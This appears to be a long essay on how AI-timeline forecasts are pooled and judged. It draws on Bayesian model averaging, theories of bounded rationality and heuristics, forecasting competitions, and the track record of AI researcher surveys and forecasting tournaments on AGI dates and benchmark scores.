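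Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, takes a median of its users' answers to yes-or-no questions, giving recent forecasts more weight. This deals with stale forecasts, but a user who updates after seeing the crowd's forecast counts as much as one with new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports the median of each group. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids pooling and publishes its forecasters' dates side by side, leaving readers to combine them.

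Taking the median doesn't require a prior or an estimate of how correlated the forecasts are, and one extreme answer can't move it far. But it discards information that a Bayesian would use. Forecasts of 39%, 40% and 99% have the same median as 10%, 40% and 70%, even though the person who says 99% may know something the others don't. Reporting separate medians for experts and practised forecasters shows whether the groups disagree, but not whether any agreement between them comes from separate evidence.

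### Averaging over models

The same questions come up when the forecasts come from models instead of people. Suppose three models give AGI by 2035 a probability of 80%, 40% and 5%, and a forecaster gives them weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The combined probability is

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.53

or 53%. The arithmetic is that of a linear pool. In Bayesian model averaging, however, each weight has a definite meaning: it is the probability that this model is the true one, given the data so far. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* traces the method back to Morris's work on experts.

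Bayes' rule says how to calculate the weights:

weight of a model ∝ prior weight × probability that the model gave to the data

If the three models started with equal weights and gave the latest measurements probabilities of 10%, 6% and 4%, their weights are now 50%, 30% and 20%. If they then give the next set of measurements probabilities of 30%, 10% and 1%, the weights become 82%, 16% and 1%, and the combined forecast rises to 73%. Davidson did something similar when he gave less weight to the versions of his prior that had made AGI likely before 2020. Lifland and colleagues applied the same rule within a single model when they discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate of the acceleration.

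Bayesian updating only works if each model assigns a probability to the data before they arrive, and most models of AI progress give just a date or a trend line. The models also have to make different predictions about those data. An exponential and a superexponential curve can predict nearly the same time horizon for next year, so next year's measurement will leave their weights close to what the forecaster initially chose, even if their dates for the Automated Coder are many years apart.

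Most weights therefore come from judgement. Equal weights do too, because they depend on how the forecaster counts the models. Equal weights on the three models give 42%. Adding a slightly altered copy of the most optimistic model as a fourth raises the result to 51%, even though there is no new evidence. The copy should share its original's weight, but it is hard to say how much weight two partly overlapping models, such as Kwa's and the AI Futures Model, should share.

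The calculation also assumes that one of the models is right. With enough data, the weights will concentrate on the model that fits best, even if all of them are wrong. A forecaster can set some weight aside for that possibility, but then has to estimate how likely AGI is if every model is wrong. If 20% goes to "none of these" and the other weights shrink in proportion, the three models contribute 42 percentage points, and the total is between 42% and 62%, depending on that estimate.

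## Why might a rational forecaster use a shortcut?

To average models by Bayes' rule, a forecaster needs the probability that each one is true, and usually has to guess it. Economists had a similar problem with their standard theory of choice, which assumes that people know all their options, the probability of every outcome and how much they would value it. Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found AI research, saw no evidence that anyone can make these calculations in a complex situation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed defining rational behaviour by what people can do with the information and computing ability they have. The theories of bounded rationality that followed agree that people with limited time take shortcuts, but disagree about when that is a mistake.

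### Taking the first option that is good enough

In Simon's theory, a person sets an aspiration level (the least they will accept), looks at the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. His example is a house seller who is satisfied with any price above $15,000. The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. Simon called this satisficing in a 1956 sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*.

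A shortcut can make an impossible problem manageable. Simon estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10^24 ways. By looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position, instead of the best move, he could decide after examining fewer than 100 of those sequences.

Simon also worked out how a fully informed seller would set the aspiration level. Suppose the house has to go within three days, and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000. On the third day the seller must take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day it pays to refuse anything lower. Half of the second day's offers are higher, and those average $17,500. With two days left, the seller can therefore expect

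0.5 × $17,500 + 0.5 × $15,000 = $16,250

which is the least to accept on the first day. But this calculation requires the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon thought that a real seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search eventually ends.

Suppose a forecaster has one afternoon to estimate when AI will reach a time horizon of a working month. They might be satisfied with any date derived from published data by a method they can explain. All of METR's trend lines meet that standard. According to Simon's theory, the forecaster uses the first one they find and stops looking. Their answer is then February 2027, September 2027 or July 2028, depending on which doubling time they read about first. Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order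 in which people examine their options.

### Answering an easier question

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman consider heuristics generally useful but show that they cause systematic errors. They use the word for more than deliberately chosen rules, and most of the heuristics they describe are habits that people follow without noticing.

Anchoring is the habit of starting from some number and adjusting it too little. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower, and then estimated that percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. So about 36% of the difference between two irrelevant numbers carried over into the estimates, and paying people for accuracy didn't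 reduce the effect. If published dates influenced forecasters as strongly, someone who first read "2038" would give a date about 3.6 years later than someone who first read "2028", even if both saw the same evidence.

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, people who heard a list of men's and women's names thought that the sex with the more famous names was also the more numerous. For the same reason, a forecaster who has just watched an AI agent build a working program may overestimate how often agents succeed.

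*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) explains availability and similar habits as attribute substitution, in which someone faced with a hard question answers an easier, related one. Kahneman's Nobel lecture describes a strict test. Researchers wrote a personality sketch of a student, Tom W., who resembled students in small fields more than those in large ones. One group ranked nine fields by how closely he resembled a typical student in each, and another estimated the fields' relative sizes. A third group, of graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. They knew the sketch came from tests of doubtful validity, so they should have relied mainly on field size. Yet their average ranking correlated at 0.97 with the resemblance ranking, even though resemblance correlated at −0.65 with size.

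A forecaster asked when AI will replace AI researchers could likewise answer the easier question of how impressive the newest model seems. The two answers are related, which is why the swap is hard to notice. (Anchoring is not a case of substitution. It brings a particular answer to mind but leaves the question the same.)

Tversky and Kahneman also predict that the forecaster's range will be too narrow. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, about 30% of the true values fell outside, instead of 2%. The error also depended on how the question was asked. One group named values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high or too low. Events this group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median values and stated the odds. They were too cautious,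 giving an average of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

Surveys of AI researchers use much the same two wordings, and Grace and colleagues averaged the answers. This experiment somewhat supports averaging, because the average of 10% and 34% is 22%, close to the true rates.

People also misjudge the probability of sequences of events. In one study, most people preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance (0.9^7), to a bet with a 50% chance. They also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. A forecaster with the same habit would overestimate the chance that seven independent steps, each 90% likely, all succeed. They would also underestimate the chance that at least one of seven independent problems stops a trend. Both errors make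 uninterrupted progress look too likely.

### Exponential-growth bias

Another habit, called exponential-growth bias, pushes forecasts the other way. People tend to underestimate exponential growth because they extend it in something closer to a straight line. Suppose a time horizon has just risen from four hours to eight in four months. Someone who adds four hours every four months expects it to reach 24 hours after 16 more months, but four more doublings would bring it to 128 hours.

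Tversky and Kahneman found a similar error in multiplication. They gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. They proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little. Two multiplications give 6 in ascending order and 336 in descending order, which would explain why the second group guessed higher.

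A logarithmic chart largely removes the need for this kind of guessing, because exponential growth appears as a straight line that the forecaster can extend with a ruler. This method has its own bias, because the forecaster can just as easily extend the line past the point where the causes of the growth have run out.

Some of these shortcuts make forecast dates too early and others make them too late, so we can't tell from the theory which way a given forecast will be wrong. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) makes a similar complaint about psychology, where researchers have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation.

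### When ignoring information improves a forecast

The reason given so far for using a shortcut is that a full analysis is impossible or too much work. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that a heuristic can be more accurate than a full analysis even if gathering information and computing take no effort. The paper calls this a less-is-more effect.

Their evidence concerns two rules for guessing which of two things scores higher, such as which of two schools has more dropouts or which of two cities has more people. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and weights them equally. Take-the-best checks the cues one at a time, starting with the one that is most often right, and decides on the first cue that differs between the two options. If the best cue to a city's size is whether it has a top-division football team, and only one of the two cities has one, take-the-best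 picks that city as the larger.

A 1999 test compared both rules with multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for every cue. In each of 20 data sets, the researchers fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half better than tallying but predicted the second half worse. Take-the-best made the best predictions, although it used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other methods. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess the result, the audiences typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

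### Bias, variance and noise

To explain such results, Gigerenzer and Brighton split the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If a forecaster applied the same method to many samples of data from the same source, bias would be the gap between the average forecast and the true value, and variance would be the average squared distance of a forecast from that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. The average squared error is the sum of squared bias, variance and average squared noise, because the cross terms cancel on average when the sum of the three deviations is squared.

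Suppose a simple rule gives dates that are two years too late on average, and its answer varies by about one year from sample to sample. Its bias² is 4 and its variance is 1. A flexible model is right on average, but it has more parameters to estimate, so its answer varies by about three years. Its bias² is 0 and its variance is 9. Noise is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

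| Amount of data | Simple rule | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Twice as much | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 |
| Four times as much | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 | 0 + 2.25 = 2.25 |

A flexible model's variance typically falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, while a fixed rule's bias stays the same. The simple rule is therefore more accurate with little data, the two are equally accurate when the data double, and the flexible model is more accurate with any more data than that.

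Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves always fit the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. In an artificial example where the true curve had degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve could match the true shape.

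This example supports using few parameters to forecast AI, as Kwa did, because there is so little data. But the forecaster in the example knows the bias and variance of each method. Nobody knows them for forecasts of AGI, because measuring them takes many samples and a known answer. Waiting for four times the data may not help either, since the benefit depends on the new data coming from the same process as the old, and AI companies keep changing how they train their models.

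Earlier studies found that tallying does well when the cues are correlated, they explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, and there are at most ten cases per cue. Someone who uses five indicators to compare 15 record-setting AI models has three cases per cue, and the indicators are surely correlated. Whether they explain more than half of the variation depends on the target. Time horizons follow their trend closely, so better weights might help predict next year's record, but nobody knows how much of the variation in AGI's arrival date any indicator explains.

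Gigerenzer and Brighton found in simulations that whether a simple rule beats a more elaborate one depends on the environment. In one environment, take-the-best had no bias, but a more elaborate version of the rule still did better because it had less variance. In another, take-the-best did better. They call the fit between a rule and its environment ecological rationality, which Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, describe as using the structure of the information in an environment. A heuristic therefore has to be evaluated for a particular environment.

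### Simple and complex methods in practice

In the 20 data sets, the schools or cities in the test half resembled those in the other half, but an AI forecaster has to predict a future that may not resemble the past. Comparisons of forecasting methods are closer to that task.

Green and Armstrong reviewed comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods in *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015). They called a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand how it works. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers, and the balance of evidence didn't favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers with quantitative results, complex methods had 27% larger errors on average. Green and Armstrong had long argued for simple methods, and some of the papers came from a special journal issue that their review introduced. The comparisons also covered very different problems,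 so a forecaster can't use the average to predict the result for any one of them.

Forecasting competitions avoid some of this, because the organisers keep the answers hidden until everybody has submitted. In the M4 competition of 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics. Six entries used machine learning alone, and all of them did worse than a plain average of three standard smoothing methods. However, the winner was a complicated hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing (a weighted average that gives recent values more weight). Its errors were nearly 10% smaller than those of the plain average.

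In the M5 competition of 2020, teams forecast daily sales at ten Walmart stores. The winning entry used machine learning, and its errors were more than 20% smaller than those of the best simple benchmark. Complexity alone did not help much, since fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark.

The amount and kind of data probably explain much of the difference. M5 had more than five years of daily sales for over 3,000 products, along with prices and a calendar of events. The series were also related, so a model could use one product's sales to help predict another's. Many M4 series were short and largely unrelated. This puts M5 further down the table above. Forecasters of AI progress are nearer the top, because they have only a dozen or two record-setting models and no set of similar technologies to learn from.

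*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos et al., 2021) compared Google Flu Trends with an extremely simple rule. Google's model used the volume of many search terms to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were related to flu. The rule used one data point, predicting that this week's share would equal the most recent one published by the health authorities. Over about eight years of weekly data, the average error was 0.38 percentage points for Google's model and 0.20 for the rule. Google's model relied on the searches that had accompanied flu in earlier years, but people's reasons for searching changed, for instance during heavy news coverage of swine flu. The simple rule could miss a change only until the next official figure came out.

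This rule worked because the flu rate usually changes little within a week or two. A forecaster who applied it directly to AI's time horizon, predicting that it would stay at its latest value, would be wrong by a factor of two within months. The closer equivalent is to assume that the most recent growth rate will continue. This method adapts quickly when progress speeds up, but it relies on very few measurements, so its forecasts have high variance.

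### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths bring the benefits of a method and the effort it takes into one formula. A resource-rational person uses the method h that maximises

expected value of the result of h − expected cost of using h

The cost is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. Suppose a forecaster can choose between three methods, with invented values for the resulting forecasts. (Kwa's eight-parameter model took about 15 hours.)

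| Method | Hours | Value of the forecast | Net value at 5 per hour | Net value at 1 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a published median | 0.25 | 60 | 58.75 | 59.75 |
| Extend a trend line | 1 | 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Build a small structural model | 15 | 130 | 55 | 115 |

The forecaster should extend the trend line if an hour is worth 5 and build the model if it is worth 1. With only an afternoon, they can't build the model whatever an hour is worth, so the theory predicts the trend line in both cases. Higher stakes justify more work. If all the forecasts were ten times as valuable, the model would be worth building even at 5 per hour, provided there was time.

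Lieder and Griffiths also describe a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix that can explain why people use conventional assumptions. In this model, a decision-maker can't attend to thousands of variables, so they choose a few based on how much each one varies, how much it affects the decision and how much effort it takes to consider. They set the others to default values.

A forecaster can sensibly leave METR's choice of the geometric mean alone, since changing it would hardly move a forecast. They should spend most of their time on assumptions that matter more, such as the growth factor in the AI Futures Model, which can move the date for the Automated Coder by about two decades. If they think a deliberate slowdown of AI is at all likely, they should also examine the assumption that there won't be one. But people often learn how much a variable matters only by examining it.

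Simon had anticipated a formula of this kind. He wrote that if people knew how much effort searching takes, one could calculate how long they should keep searching. But he mainly argued that they generally don't know this. Working out the best method before each forecast would be harder than making the forecast.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that people don't have to solve the formula in their heads, because they already have good methods for most everyday decisions from evolution, learning and experience. This answer is reasonable for catching a ball or choosing a meal, but much weaker for AI forecasting, because nobody has had the chance to learn from a long series of AGI forecasts which methods are worth the time. Lieder and Griffiths allow for such cases with a second version of the formula, which selects the best method given only what the person has been able to find out. They add that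 people may even need heuristics to choose which heuristics to use.

### What counts as an error?

Each theory implies a different judgment of a forecaster who knows about a shortage of AI chips but extends the trend line without adjusting for it.

Tversky and Kahneman compare judgements with the rules of probability and statistics. In one experiment, people read short descriptions of professionals from a group of 100 and estimated the chance that each was an engineer. Some believed that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have been (0.7/0.3)² = 5.44 times as high in the first case, but the two sets of estimates were nearly the same. That is an error whatever the professionals' real jobs were. By the same reasoning, the forecaster is wrong to leave out relevant evidence, even if the date turns out to be correct.

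Gigerenzer and Brighton would compare how well trend lines predict with and without such adjustments. If forecasters who adjust for shortages usually make their forecasts worse, perhaps because they overreact to news, then it was right to ignore the shortage. They criticise the earlier research because nearly all its experiments were designed to show that people break some rule of logic or probability, and did not test whether breaking it made them less accurate.

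Simon cares whether the date was good enough for its purpose. He accepts that we can ask which of two procedures is more rational, but says that doing so requires a broader standard that covers both, and that people should say which standard they are using. Lieder and Griffiths supply such a standard, under which ignoring the shortage was a mistake if adjusting for it would have improved the forecast enough to justify the extra work.

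The accuracy test requires a record of similar forecasts with known outcomes, which exists for next year's benchmark scores but not for AGI. The test that weighs value against effort requires estimates of both. Only the test by the rules of probability can be applied on the day of the forecast, and it detects only inconsistency. A forecaster whose probabilities are perfectly consistent can still start from a bad prior and be wrong by decades.

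### Can the cost of thinking excuse any mistake?

If a shortcut is rational whenever the alternative takes too much time, a forecaster can defend almost any mistake by saying that avoiding it would have taken too long. Of the three methods in the table, building the model is best if an hour is worth less than about 2.1 (30/14), copying is best if it is worth more than about 53 (40/0.75), and extending the trend line is best in between. So whichever method the forecaster used, someone can afterwards find a value of time that makes it the right choice.

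Even then, the theory rules out some choices. Spending 20 hours on a forecast worth 120 is never best, because the small structural model takes less time and gives a better forecast. But most excuses are for methods that were quicker and less accurate, and the formula can't rule out those excuses until someone sets a value for an hour of work.

Lieder and Griffiths's procedure requires researchers to first state the problem, the mental operations available, how much time and effort each operation takes, and how much accuracy is worth. They then derive the best method, and only afterwards compare it with what people do.

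This procedure can show that people make mistakes. In some experiments, participants watch moving dots and judge whether more of them go left or right, trying to earn as many points per second as possible. The scoring determines what time is worth, so researchers can calculate how long participants should watch. Participants watch for too long, whereas critics of human judgement usually say that people decide too quickly.

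The reply has a weak point in the last step of the procedure. If the predictions don't match what people do, researchers may revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes. That is normal in science as long as the revised assumptions are then tested on new predictions. If researchers only adjust them until the behaviour looks rational, the objection still applies. Lieder and Griffiths don't assume that everyone will turn out to be rational, since they allow an analysis to end with a large mismatch if the researchers have made a reasonable attempt to model people's limits. They also say that they offer a method for building models of thought, not a new standard for judging people, so a forecaster who uses it as a defence goes beyond what they claim for it.

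To specify the trade-off before seeing the outcome, an AI forecaster would have to write down the available hours, the assumptions left at their defaults and the size of error that would matter. This would still leave open whose hours and benefits to count. Suppose copying also protects the forecaster's reputation, as Keynes noted of conventional mistakes, and this raises a copied median's value to the forecaster from 60 to 110. At 5 per hour, copying now has a net value of 108.75 and beats the trend line's 95. A government that relies on the forecast gets none of the protection and spends none of the hours, so the copied median is still worth 60 to the government, the trend line 100 and the structural model 130.

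## What have forecasters of AI got wrong, and does bounded rationality explain it?

A shortcut that works in one environment can fail in another, so forecasters need a record of past forecasts to learn which shortcuts work for AI. Survey teams have asked researchers nearly the same question in different words. Many forecasts of AI test scores have also reached their target dates since 2022, and some were far too low while others were too high.

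### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It instead asks a smaller group of respondents when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues call the two questions logically similar. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but in every edition it has been at least half a century later.

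| Answers collected | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The third row comes from the 2,778 respondents to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts published the newest edition of the survey in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarises it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. The team says it is unclear why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording may contribute.

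The 2016 answers contain a similar contradiction. Respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to do every task in 74 years, but to take 124 years to be able to do an AI researcher's job. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109. AI research is one of the tasks, so machines cannot do every task before they can do AI research. Both groups also expected machines to replace surgeons long before AI researchers, an order that looks doubtful now that AI is speeding up AI research.

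Vague definitions could explain part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for the research organisation RAND, write that the question about occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question only asks when the machines could be built. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and people checked it. If Sarma and colleagues read deployment into the question, many respondents probably did too.

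Attribute substitution is another possible explanation. The word "task" may make a researcher think of the latest AI results, while "occupation" may bring to mind nurses, judges and a world without jobs. Kahneman and Frederick would test this by asking a third group to rate how strange each outcome seems. If those ratings predicted the dates as closely as resemblance predicted the rankings of Tom W.'s field of study, substitution would be a good explanation. No AI survey appears to have included such a group.

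A simpler explanation is that respondents spend very little time on each answer. Grace and colleagues kept the 2016 survey to 12 minutes so that people without strong views would also take part. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether respondents really expect AI to surpass people at everything and then not replace them in their jobs for generations, and suspects that they did not think about it very hard. A rough guess may well be the right amount of work for a busy researcher, in Lieder and Griffiths's sense, but the survey's readers still get only a rough guess.

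A survey team could separate these explanations by asking the same people both questions, pointing out the contradiction and seeing which date they change. People who had misread the question would correct their reading and keep the belief behind it. People who had guessed might change either date. AI Impacts gives the two questions to different people, so its data can't show which date a person would change.

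### Naming a year or naming a probability

Wording also affects answers to the question about tasks. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who named a year for each probability predicted waits 57% shorter than those predicted by people who stated a probability for each year. If stating probabilities implies a wait of 50 years, naming years implies about 22. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

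Anchoring could produce this difference if people's answers shift towards the years printed in the question. A survey team could test this by printing different years for different people, and Zhang and colleagues nearly did. They asked new respondents about 10, 20 and 50 years, but kept 10, 20 and 40 for 49 people who had also answered in 2016. If anchoring were at work, the people who saw "50" should have given later dates, but they gave earlier ones, with a median of 2060 compared with 2076. However, they also had an easier milestone to predict, namely machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) criticises the rewording for much the same reason.

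A cleaner test would copy the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Before giving their own dates, half of the respondents would say whether AGI will arrive before or after 2030, and the other half would answer the same question about 2080. If the two groups' median dates differed by ten years, the effect of the irrelevant anchors would be a fifth of the 50-year gap between them. This needs only one extra question per respondent, but none of these surveys seems to have asked it.

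### Is AGI always twenty years away?

Critics of AI forecasting often say that experts have always placed human-level AI about 20 years away. The best-known evidence is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. More than a third of them put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. If the predicted waits were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 80 years, only 18% would fall between 15 and 25 years.

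Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the first comparison was based on an error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had misread a spreadsheet column as showing whether each predictor was an expert, when it showed how the predictor had arrived at the prediction. When Grace's group sorted the predictors by occupation, people who worked on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This may be a selection effect, since people who expect AGI within 20 years have more reason to work on it.

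The resemblance to failed predictions is partly unavoidable. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if it looked less than 22 years ahead, so any collection of failed predictions consists mostly of short-range ones. The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on either comparison. It could come from forecasters copying a conventional time horizon, or from incentives, because a date 20 years away is near enough to attract interest but far enough away that a wrong prediction won't embarrass the forecaster soon.

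In researchers' answers, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. The expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, as it should if researchers learn nothing surprising, but then moved 18 years earlier in about two and a half years. This pattern doesn't fit forecasters keeping to a conventional distance, which would leave the wait unchanged and move the date a year later every year.

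Over a longer period, forecast dates moved both later and earlier. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys since 1972 and found that most of the medians fell between 2035 and 2050, but that after 2016 most fell between 2040 and 2070. Harder definitions explain some of the move to later dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a 2012–13 survey in which machines only had to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Respondents gave even odds of this happening by some date between 2040 and 2050. By the end of 2024, researchers gave 2042 for the much harder milestone of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

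Averages can shift because people change their minds or because different people answer. Among the 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, but it counts slightly against the idea that forecasters stick to their first answer or to a date a fixed number of years away. Over the same years, researchers brought several narrower milestones forward. In 2019 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey (or 2049 using Grace and colleagues' method of pooling the answers).

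The large jump came between the surveys of 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in that interval, and most researchers could try it for themselves. An unexpectedly high score on a mathematics benchmark had appeared in June 2022, just as the earlier survey opened, and had no visible effect on the median. This difference would fit the availability heuristic, under which people give more weight to a vivid experience than to a number in a paper. But GPT-4, a real advance, also came out between the surveys, so a careful Bayesian would have moved the date too. AI Impacts could have distinguished these explanations by asking respondents which results they knew about and how often they used the new systems.

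### Scores that arrived years early

That mathematics score is the clearest early example of an underestimate. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who taught the forecasting course with the homework example, paid the forecasting platform Hypermind to run a contest on progress in four AI benchmarks. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best system scored about 7% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Progress was slower than forecast only on a benchmark of how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

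Exponential-growth bias doesn't easily explain the miss on MATH, because the benchmark was only a few months old in August 2021 and had no trend to misread. The forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer to rise by a factor of 1.9, but they rose by a factor of 13, mostly because of a single Google model trained on technical text. The forecasters didn't know about this model. Their lack of information explains the missed score, but forecasters who recognized how little they knew should have given a much wider range.

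The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were experts on the questions' subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

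| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four unlikely outcomes in a row are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent failures would be, because all four depended on how fast language models would improve between 2022 and 2025.

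The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has asked similar questions regularly since 2025. For one question, the median forecast was that AI would score 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming-contest problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, soon after the survey closed. The problem set changes over time, so later models may score lower on later sets, but the question will resolve at 33% or more. Forecasts also varied widely, and the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

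### The three-hour forecast

In spring 2026 LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam puts the same model at about four hours, which would already have beaten all three medians.)

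There were 255 days between the survey's opening and the end of the year, so the experts' median implies a doubling time of

255 / log₂(3.4/1.5) = 255 / 1.18 = 216 days

This is close to METR's rate since 2019, one doubling every 196 days. The forecast would have been 5.8 hours with METR's rate since 2023, and 10.9 hours with its rate since 2024. The experts' answer therefore looks like a sensible trend extrapolation that used the wrong years.

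It could also be a mild case of exponential-growth bias. The record had been 15 minutes in February 2025. Adding the same number of minutes each month would have given a forecast of about 2.25 hours for the end of 2026, and keeping the growth rate constant would have given about 4.4 hours. The median forecast of 3.4 hours lies between the two.

Answers to another question point more clearly to that bias. LEAP asked when a model would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. A straight line from 1.5 hours in April 2026 through the superforecasters' forecast for the end of that year reaches eight hours in July 2028, which matches their answer. The same line for the experts reaches eight hours in September 2028, more than a year before the date they gave. So the superforecasters answered as if the horizon would grow by a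 fixed number of hours each year, and the experts as if those yearly gains would soon shrink.

This is only suggestive, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Some panellists may also have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips. The institute collects written explanations along with the forecasts, so somebody could group the panellists by whether they named a doubling time, a bottleneck or neither, and then check which group's forecasts followed a straight line.

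Part of the error came from missing information. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April, but the panel could not see METR's measurement until three weeks into the survey. By the autumn the forecasts looked worse. If recent models can do tasks of about a working week at 50% success, as The Information reported, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still 5.5, the 80% horizon is around seven hours. That would be twice the experts' forecast for the end of 2026 and close to the level they expected in 2030. This estimate relies on a second-hand figure and on a ratio measured on other tasks.

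### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, at least at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same team, compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but progress on the quantities the team could measure had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that by the middle of 2025 AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, but the best published score at that time was 74.5%. At 65% of the predicted pace, events that the scenario placed two years after its publication would take a little over three years.

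The more likely causes are ordinary modelling errors, such as the coding mistake in their timelines model and its assumption that doubling times would keep shrinking. Straight-line thinking and giving the status quo too much weight cannot explain an error in this direction. Vividness may have contributed, since people believe a detailed story more readily than its joint probability justifies, but nobody has tested whether it influenced these authors.

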